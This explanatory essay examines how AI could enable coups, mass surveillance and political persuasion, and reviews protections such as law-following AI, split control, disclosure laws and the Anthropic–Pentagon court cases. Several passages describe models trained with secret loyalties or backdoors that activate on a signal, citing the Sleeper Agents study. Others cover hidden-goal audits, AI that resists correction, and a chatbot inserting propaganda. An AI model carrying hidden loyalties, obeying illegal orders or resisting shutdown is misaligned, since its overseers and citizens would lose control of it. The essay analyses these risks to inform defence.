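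The sources of government revenue would be a better warning sign because they show more directly whom a government depends on. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If that share rose towards the 75% of revenue that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, citizens would have good reason to worry.

### When nobody is left to refuse

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs other people's help. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament held back, and legislators voted within hours to end the decree.

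Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeyed the president personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass that loyalty on to the models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into military computers or design new weapons.

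An insider could give an AI model a secret loyalty by altering its training so that it behaves normally until it receives a certain signal. The model would pass its safety tests, and the army might then install it in drones and command systems. When the insider sent the signal, the drones would obey the insider instead of their commanders.

Experiments on older models suggest that AI can be trained to hide harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 but to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a later, more reassuring experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, so outside testers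 may miss what insiders with that access could find.

The plotters' biggest problem is obtaining physical force. Software can't occupy a parliament, and most soldiers are still human. This protects democracies considerably today, but they will lose that protection as their armies automate, unless they make sure that no single person can command the machines. Plotters with much better AI than anyone else might also find ways to win without an army, such as taking control of other people's weapons.

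Plotters would also have to trust their AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous systems lack the loyalty and willingness to sacrifice that strong states rely on, and rulers can't punish them. A dictator who replaced the army with unreliable AI might lose control of the AI, which could end the dictator's rule but wouldn't restore democracy.

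Better alignment would help a dictator as well as an elected government, since either could use AI that does what its operator intends. Reducing the risk of losing control of AI could therefore make a coup easier, unless developers also trained their systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the developers themselves.

The probability of any of this is hard to estimate. Paul Christiano's one-in-three estimate concerns whether AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year, and doesn't cover whether anyone would try to use it. But a single successful takeover could be permanent, because the winners would control the machines their opponents would need to remove them.

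### When watching everyone becomes cheap

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. It could open letters and record telephone calls, but people had to read the letters and listen to the calls.

AI can do that work cheaply. Suppose an average American's messages and calls contain 10,000 words a day, and an AI model can read a million words for 20 cents. Reading everything would cost about 73 cents per person a year, or roughly $250 million for the whole country. Collecting and storing the data would cost more, but the United States already spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence. Cameras are becoming easier to monitor too. Bullock and colleagues describe AI analysing video continuously, whereas police now usually look at footage only after someone reports a crime.

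A government could use AI surveillance to identify organisers before a protest grew, and people who knew they were being watched might stay at home. Rulers would then face less pressure to listen. The best evidence that surveillance can reduce protest comes from China and concerns an earlier generation of AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After local unrest, officials bought more facial-recognition technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more, for commercial customers as well as the government. Repression can therefore help a country's AI industry, which is a reason to doubt that dictatorships will fall behind because they are not free.

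The unrest data come from a database built from news reports, so some of the decline might reflect less reporting. The study also can't show how much newer AI would add. Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, but language models can also read what they write and summarise it for the police. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, using travel bookings and police records. The request doesn't show that anyone built such a system.

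China also exports surveillance technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies, according to a second study by the four economists who wrote *AI-tocracy*, cited by Carvalho. Established democracies may be tempted to use similar tools themselves, which the political scientist Steven Feldstein discusses in an essay listed in Journal of Democracy's *Can Democracy Survive AI?*.

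Courts and legislatures have their best chance to stop AI surveillance before the government collects messages or combines databases, because a later government could search the records for any purpose. People can also use encryption and their own AI to hide what they do. Bullock and colleagues expect a contest between those who want to make society easier to observe and those who want to stay hidden. The state probably has the advantage unless the law restrains it, because a government can require everyone to use systems it can read.

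Even a government with good intentions could become oppressive if it enforced every rule. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Most people would find it intolerable if police punished every driver who did this. Legislators might respond by repealing bad laws, but until they did, officials could find a reason to charge almost anyone.

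### Can chatbots change voters' minds?

A ruler who could use AI to persuade people wouldn't need to threaten them. Results from two 2026 research projects seem to conflict on how close AI is to being that persuasive. In one, AI was more persuasive than world-champion debaters. In the other, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot hardly changed anyone's views.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for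 prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat them, and 43 returned for the second experiment after studying how it had won.

The AI was more persuasive each time. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the different human groups. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

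In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. The experiment began after four weeks of use. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

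The table shows how far each persuader moved people compared with those who had no persuasive conversation. The two projects measured opinion on different scales. Velez and colleagues used a five-point scale, which spans four points, so the table counts each of their points as 25 on a 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Project | Points moved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Hackenburg and colleagues | 4.7 |
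| Tournament winners | Hackenburg and colleagues | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Hackenburg and colleagues | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Hackenburg and colleagues | 9.7 |
| AI, one open conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues | 13–14 |
| AI, one open conversation | Velez and colleagues | About 12 |
| AI, eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Velez and colleagues | About 1 |

The projects therefore found very similar effects from one open conversation. When the results are counted as votes for a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation won over an extra 21% of participants. The hidden campaign won over an extra 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

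Hidden persuasion failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity explains only part of the gap, since adjusting for the people who never saw a mention doubles the effect, but it would have to grow tenfold to match the effect of the open conversation.

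The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income per hidden conversation, against 212 in the open one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that quantity matters a great deal. Their AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

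Timing probably mattered too, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In an earlier test about social media, they found that 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks, so fading can explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

To sway an election, a company therefore has to draw people into long political conversations, which few people seek. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. A chatbot that pushes politics into unrelated conversations is easy to catch. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball, and users noticed at once. Users found even the restrained chatbot in the experiment slightly more biased and were less willing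 to keep using it.

These results are reassuring about one kind of manipulation in a country with several competing chatbots. They are weaker evidence about a government that controls the only chatbot people may use and doesn't have to worry about losing customers. Velez and colleagues also gave their chatbot cautious instructions and didn't train it to persuade, as a determined company could. Even a small effect could decide a close election.

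Powerful people may be easier for AI to influence than the public. AI is most persuasive in long, detailed conversations, and a minister who discusses policy with an AI for hours each day has many of them. Someone who controlled that AI might need to convince only a few dozen such people.

### Haven't institutions coped before?

Skeptics can point out that democracies survived the factory, the railway, radio and television, each of which frightened people at the time. Industrial countries faced mass unemployment and revolutionary movements, and responded with pensions, public schools and legal rights for unions. Research on persuasion gives them some support, since a danger that looked enormous in the laboratory proved small in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt technology slowly, which is another reason to expect time to adjust. *Why do we need social singularity?*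 (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, observes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption.

But industrialisation also gave ordinary people more power. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that manufacturing made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, because it brought workers together and owners needed their labour. Governments created welfare states partly to prevent revolution. If AI makes workers unnecessary and protests easy to stop, it will weaken the pressure that made institutions adapt to industrialisation. Carvalho calls the industrial revolution "a cataclysmic event", and that adjustment was also slow and painful.

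The skeptical case is strongest for established democracies facing gradual change. Like Norway before it found oil, they already have voters, courts and newspapers that can respond to abuses as they appear. The case is weakest for a coup, which would abolish the institutions needed to correct it.

### What a slower pace would change

Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, governments could still use existing models to read people's messages, and those models could still out-argue champion debaters. A slowdown would therefore do little about surveillance or persuasion except give legislatures time to act before the tools improve. Competition between countries makes surveillance worse, because governments can justify it as protection against foreign spies and support the companies that build the tools. Competition between chatbots is more helpful, because users who suspect manipulation can switch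 to another one.

A slower pace would do much more to prevent a coup. The danger is greatest when a few people have AI far better than anyone else's. A race makes such a gap more likely because it makes companies secretive, and it also pushes armies to automate before they have tested whose orders the machines follow. If progress were slower, rivals could catch up and inspectors could examine each model before the next one replaced it. But a slowdown could also concentrate power if it left only one licensed developer or put every leading model under a president's control.

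Slowing AI development would mostly delay citizens' loss of bargaining power. Companies and armies that kept people in their jobs would still eventually fall behind those that replaced them. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that a country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone else might lose ground to one that didn't. In the Plan A scenario, few Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s even though governments hold AI back. Delay is still valuable because it gives people more time to demand lasting rights while employers and armies need them. A general strike would achieve very little after machines had taken over the work.

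## What protections a democracy can build while the race continues

Soldiers, officials and workers can still refuse to help a government that breaks the law. If AI replaces them, a democracy will need other checks, which will be easier to build while people can still refuse. Developers can build some of these checks into the AI. The rest depend on courts, regulators, markets and voters.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

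A 1998 federal law bars the president and White House staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular person. If a president asked anyway, officials could refuse and tell Congress. An AI agent that simply followed instructions would start the audit.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents that obey the law even when the person in charge tells them not to. The agents would have legal duties but not a person's legal rights. In an essay for Lawfare, they propose that AI should do high-stakes government work only if it has been trained to refuse to violate a core set of constitutional and criminal prohibitions. They call AI without this training "AI henchmen". Limiting the duty to core prohibitions matters because an AI that insisted on every minor rule would also be oppressive.

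Law-following AI would make a coup harder and would prevent smaller abuses, such as the illegal audit. Developers already train their models to refuse some requests, but no federal statute requires a government's AI to refuse unlawful orders.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can train lasting legal compliance into an agent, and the experiments on hidden loyalties give some reason to agree. A dishonest official could also get around this training by lying to the agent about the facts, or by dividing an illegal plan into harmless-looking tasks for several agents.

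Even an honest AI agent needs someone to tell it what the law means. Government lawyers have sometimes approved actions that courts would probably have rejected, such as torture after the September 2001 attacks. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's. If a president's AI decided what the law allowed, the president's other AIs could faithfully follow its interpretation and still do whatever the president wanted.

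In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025), a programmer, proposes making the courts' interpretation of the law binding on the government's AI. Fisher also wants auditors to examine the training data and methods behind any AI the government buys, because its creators could hide a back door that auditors wouldn't find by examining the finished model alone. AI could do these audits and then erase what it had learned, to protect trade secrets.

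But the auditing AI might have a back door too. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people check the first auditor and each trusted AI helps check the next. Several independently built AIs would also audit one another, so one corrupt system couldn't compromise the rest. The relay has to start while people still do enough of the work to notice tampering. OpenAI's agents already do much of its research, so there may be little time left to start. The auditors might also share flaws, since companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

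### Rules that stop one person from commanding the machines

A law-following AI would still obey a legal order that was part of an illegal plan. Governments can reduce this danger by dividing control of the AI. Thousands of officials could use it for ordinary work, but no one could change its instructions, retrain it or turn off its record-keeping without approval from people who answer to different bosses.

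American nuclear forces require at least two people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon, but the president alone can order its use. A similar rule for AI would do little against a coup if it applied to technicians but not to the president.

Fisher would give Congress some of the control. Its members would have AI as good as the executive branch's and, between them, as much compute. Their AI would read all the inputs and outputs of the executive's AI agents, including the agents' reasoning. If Congress found unconstitutional behaviour, it could quickly stop paying for the executive's compute. Fisher thinks speed is essential because AI could do years' worth of damage to democracy in a month.

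No legislature has anything close to this. Congress does have inspectors general, whom a 1978 law placed inside federal agencies to look for wrongdoing. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. An automated inspector would be just as easy to remove if the executive owned the computers it ran on.

Fisher's plan has other weaknesses. A president's party often controls Congress and may not want to investigate. A quick cut-off could disable air defences during a war, and reading every government agent's work would expose much of citizens' private information to Congress. Congress could avoid some of these problems by keeping its monitors on separate computers, hiding personal details unless a judge allowed access, and exempting a short list of defensive systems from the cut-off. But the exempted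 systems would need a different check, because they are also the most useful in a coup.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its models by contract. The Pentagon had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025, and in the autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

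Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work that had nothing to do with the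 military.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which applied different laws and reached different results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The presidential order, the ban on contractors and a label under a military procurement law | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 security law |
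| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, since nothing suggested that it would sabotage Claude | Yes, since it shapes what Claude will do, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government punished the company for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

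The courts also emphasised different facts. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, because the company couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no way to enforce the limits. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic trains its values into Claude, and that its restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version.

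The second ruling doesn't overturn the first, since each concerns a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in effect.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could also make law-following AI harder to build. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that good intentions are no defence. A developer who trained an AI to refuse unlawful orders might fit that definition whenever officials insisted that an order was lawful. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was meant for deliberate subversion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning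 that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Congress could settle this by stating that refusing an unlawful order is never a supply-chain risk.

### Why a company's refusal isn't enough

The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument that a company shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a technology that missions depend on (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that can veto mass surveillance could also veto a legitimate operation.

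A company's refusal is also easy to get round. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company's terms or owners can change. If a company can't see what its customer is doing, it may never learn that the customer has broken the contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon.

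Anthropic's stand showed the public where the law was weak. An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only from what the law forbids, and American law lets agencies buy large amounts of personal data, including location records, that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. AI makes such data far more revealing. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to end most of these purchases, but the Senate didn't pass the bill. Montana restricted such purchases by its own police in 2025. Amodei wants Congress to close this loophole and to ban any use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, including by the police.

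Rules for weapons are further along. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't clearly define those levels, and a Secretary of War could rewrite it. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would put the principle into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record why it chose a target. It would also prohibit AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

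The draft has gaps. It endorses autonomous weapons in general, and its protections against domestic surveillance are vaguer than those in several rival bills. It would also rely on a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong rules in the final defence bill.

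Amodei would go further and give courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, authority over autonomous weapons. A judge or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. This is the most direct protection against an automated coup. But an enemy might find the switch, and a general planning a coup would try to disconnect it first.

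### Disclosure, testing and whistleblowers

Courts and legislatures can't respond to a danger they don't know about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting dangers. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws.

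SB 53 defines danger narrowly. Its clause on loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, so it wouldn't cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A separate clause on AI that deceives its developer might. The law's special whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who found that the chief executive had given a model a secret loyalty might have to rely on other laws. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what the median OpenAI researcher's AI use would cost over 14 months at October's rate.

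The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, including social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Developers of general-purpose AI have had to document their models since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to take effect that month, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028.

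The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written the first binding international treaty on AI and democracy. The treaty requires governments to protect elections, courts and human rights from harmful uses of AI and to give people a way to complain. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed early. It can come into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it, and a year after it opened none had done so.

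The treaty's exemptions matter more here than its slow start. It leaves out national defence entirely and doesn't require governments to apply it to national security. Each government can also choose how far the treaty's own rules bind private companies. The EU's AI Act likewise exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The treaty and the Act would protect someone treated unfairly by a welfare office's algorithm, but would do little to stop an army from preparing its AI for a coup.

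Mandatory testing could fill part of this gap. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that independent testers check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could then block a dangerous model. The list should also include secret loyalties. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden goal suggested that testers would need access to the training data as well as the model.

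### Competition and wide access

Competition policy tries to keep any one company from getting far better AI than everyone else. Disclosure would make such a company's power public but wouldn't reduce it. Regulators can block mergers, stop a dominant company from tying its AI to its other products, and make it easier for customers to switch. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, to keep the company from extending its dominance in search to AI.

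These tools are slow. The government had sued Google almost five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Companies can also design deals to avoid merger review, for instance by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the company. And competition law is better at stopping a company from abusing its position than at undoing a lead it gained by inventing something better.

Public ownership is another way to spread access. In *AGI and Democracy*, a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal (2024) favoured a "public option", AI that a public body develops for the public interest alongside private companies. They saw the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power, as a possible start, but thought it would need roughly ten times the commitment.

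Fisher would give everyone a guaranteed amount of compute that they could never sell. The amount would have to be modest, because dividing the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person about three and a half minutes of one chip's time a day. That is enough for a useful assistant but not enough to compete with a company that has a million chips, unless people pooled their shares.

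Amodei suggests a narrower right that may do more. Anyone facing a fine, prosecution or other adverse government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would help a small business contest a tax bill that an AI had prepared. No such right exists yet, and it would do little if the government could ignore court rulings.

### Shared income and ownership

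Workers who lose their jobs to AI need income as well as access to the technology. Anthropic published a policy framework for these workers in June 2026, alongside Amodei's essay. Wage insurance, one of the measures Amodei describes, would pay people the difference if they had to take a lower-paid job. Someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would get up to $20,000. A smaller US program for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. It closed to new groups of workers in 2022.

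Wage insurance encourages people to keep working and might slow the loss of their bargaining power. But it helps only those who find another job. If AI did nearly everything better and more cheaply, most people would need an income that didn't depend on wages. Amodei suggests an investment account for every citizen in that case, or a basic income that the government could fund by taxing AI companies or capital gains.

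The United States already has a small version of these accounts. A 2025 tax law provides $1,000 to invest in the stock market for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that money grew by 5% a year after inflation, each child would have about $2,400 at 18. Paying out $30,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate would require $750,000, more than 300 times as much. Faster growth would help, but the accounts could provide enough to live on only with a much larger public contribution.

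The form of the payment also affects how easily a government can take it away. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the constitution didn't guarantee the money. A government would find it harder to take shares that people already owned in their own names. But owning a few shares through an investment fund wouldn't give anyone much say over an AI company, since the fund's managers usually cast the votes.

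### Letting the public decide

The protections described so far are meant to limit the damage from advanced AI once someone builds it. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. Like supporters of a ban, they object to a few companies making this choice for everyone, because in a democracy people govern together as equals. Besides safety rules, they want the public to give an explicit "greenlight" before the work goes ahead.

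One objection is that nobody voted on the internet or the car either. A stronger one is that elected governments have been free to stop AI companies and haven't, but a legislature that never votes on a question hasn't really answered it. AGI also differs from the car because, as Lazar and Pascal emphasise, it could take over the work of governing. If it governed better than people did, officials would be tempted to let it run more and more of the government, and then to let it choose the priorities. Democracy could end this way without a coup, because people would have stopped making the decisions.

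They also doubt that AI companies give the public democratic control by inviting comments on how their models should behave, because the companies still choose the questions and can ignore the answers.

Citizens' assemblies are one way to let the public do more than submit comments. Organisers choose people by lot to match the population, let them question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, in which 66% voted to lift a constitutional ban that politicians had avoided addressing for decades. France's assembly on climate made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many. Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen people about AI in 2024, but their conclusions were only advisory.

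The Irish assembly mattered because a binding vote followed it. An assembly on superintelligence would need something similar, such as a guaranteed vote in the legislature within a few months. Fisher imagines millions of assemblies, with AI organising them and unemployed people giving their time. But whoever controlled that AI could choose what the members read. Given how persuasive AI is in long conversations, an assembly should probably get its evidence from people, or at least from several competing AI systems.

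### Where the protections get in each other's way

Wide access can give criminals dangerous abilities. Fisher would allow open models that are capable enough to help citizens watch their government, but not capable enough to build weapons of mass destruction or break into secure computers. This limit will be hard to enforce because people can modify a model after downloading it. A person defending themselves against the government might also need a model too dangerous to release. A lawyer could use it on their behalf under supervision, as lawyers with security clearances now handle secret evidence.

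An AI designed to refuse illegal orders may misjudge the law and refuse legal ones. Its operators need to be able to correct it, and an AI that resisted correction would be a step towards loss of control. The safest compromise is an AI that may decline a task and report it but never prevents authorised people from shutting it down. Those people could then replace it with a more obedient AI, so control must also be divided among several parties.

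A government that relied on AI companies' taxes to support everyone would have less reason to regulate them. Saving the tax revenue in a diversified fund would reduce this dependence. A regulator that can block unsafe models could also use that power to threaten a company that criticises the president. Amodei therefore wants to limit the regulator to the four listed dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

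### What has to come first, and what could survive

A democracy can improve wage insurance after people start losing their jobs, but to be safe, it has to decide whose orders its army's machines will follow before the army automates.

| Protection | When it needs to be in place | What a hostile government could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI and split control | Before AI takes over police, military or senior official work | Retrain the AI or buy another |
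| Limits on surveillance and weapons | Before agencies combine their data or deploy the weapons | Ignore the law or declare an emergency |
| Disclosure, testing and whistleblowers | While people still do enough of the work to notice wrongdoing | Replace the regulators and prosecute the whistleblowers |
| Competition and wide access | Before one company has a decisive lead | Favour one company or take it over |
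| Shared income and ownership | Legal rights early; larger payments as jobs disappear | Stop the payments or tax the accounts |
| Public decision-making | Before companies build superintelligence | Ignore the result |

No protection on this list would stop a government that already controlled an obedient robot army. Against a government still seeking that control, the best protections are those it can't cancel by itself. It can't search records that nobody kept, or recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. If several independent bodies held the keys to thousands of weapons, the government would need time to retrain those weapons, and judges, journalists and soldiers could use that time to resist.

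Protections outside the national government's control are also harder to remove. California can enforce SB 53 whoever is president, although Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU can fine an American company that ignores its rules, as long as the company wants European customers. A Pentagon directive or a promise in a supplier's contract is much weaker, as Anthropic found when it lost the Pentagon as a customer over its contract terms.

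A government can also choose what to automate last. AI could process tax refunds and permits for years while people kept the jobs that a coup would depend on, such as commanding troops, guarding data centres, making arrests and counting votes. This would cost money, and an army facing a faster, automated enemy might not be able to keep people involved in every decision. But the need to match a foreign army is no reason to replace the police officers at a protest or the officials at a polling station.
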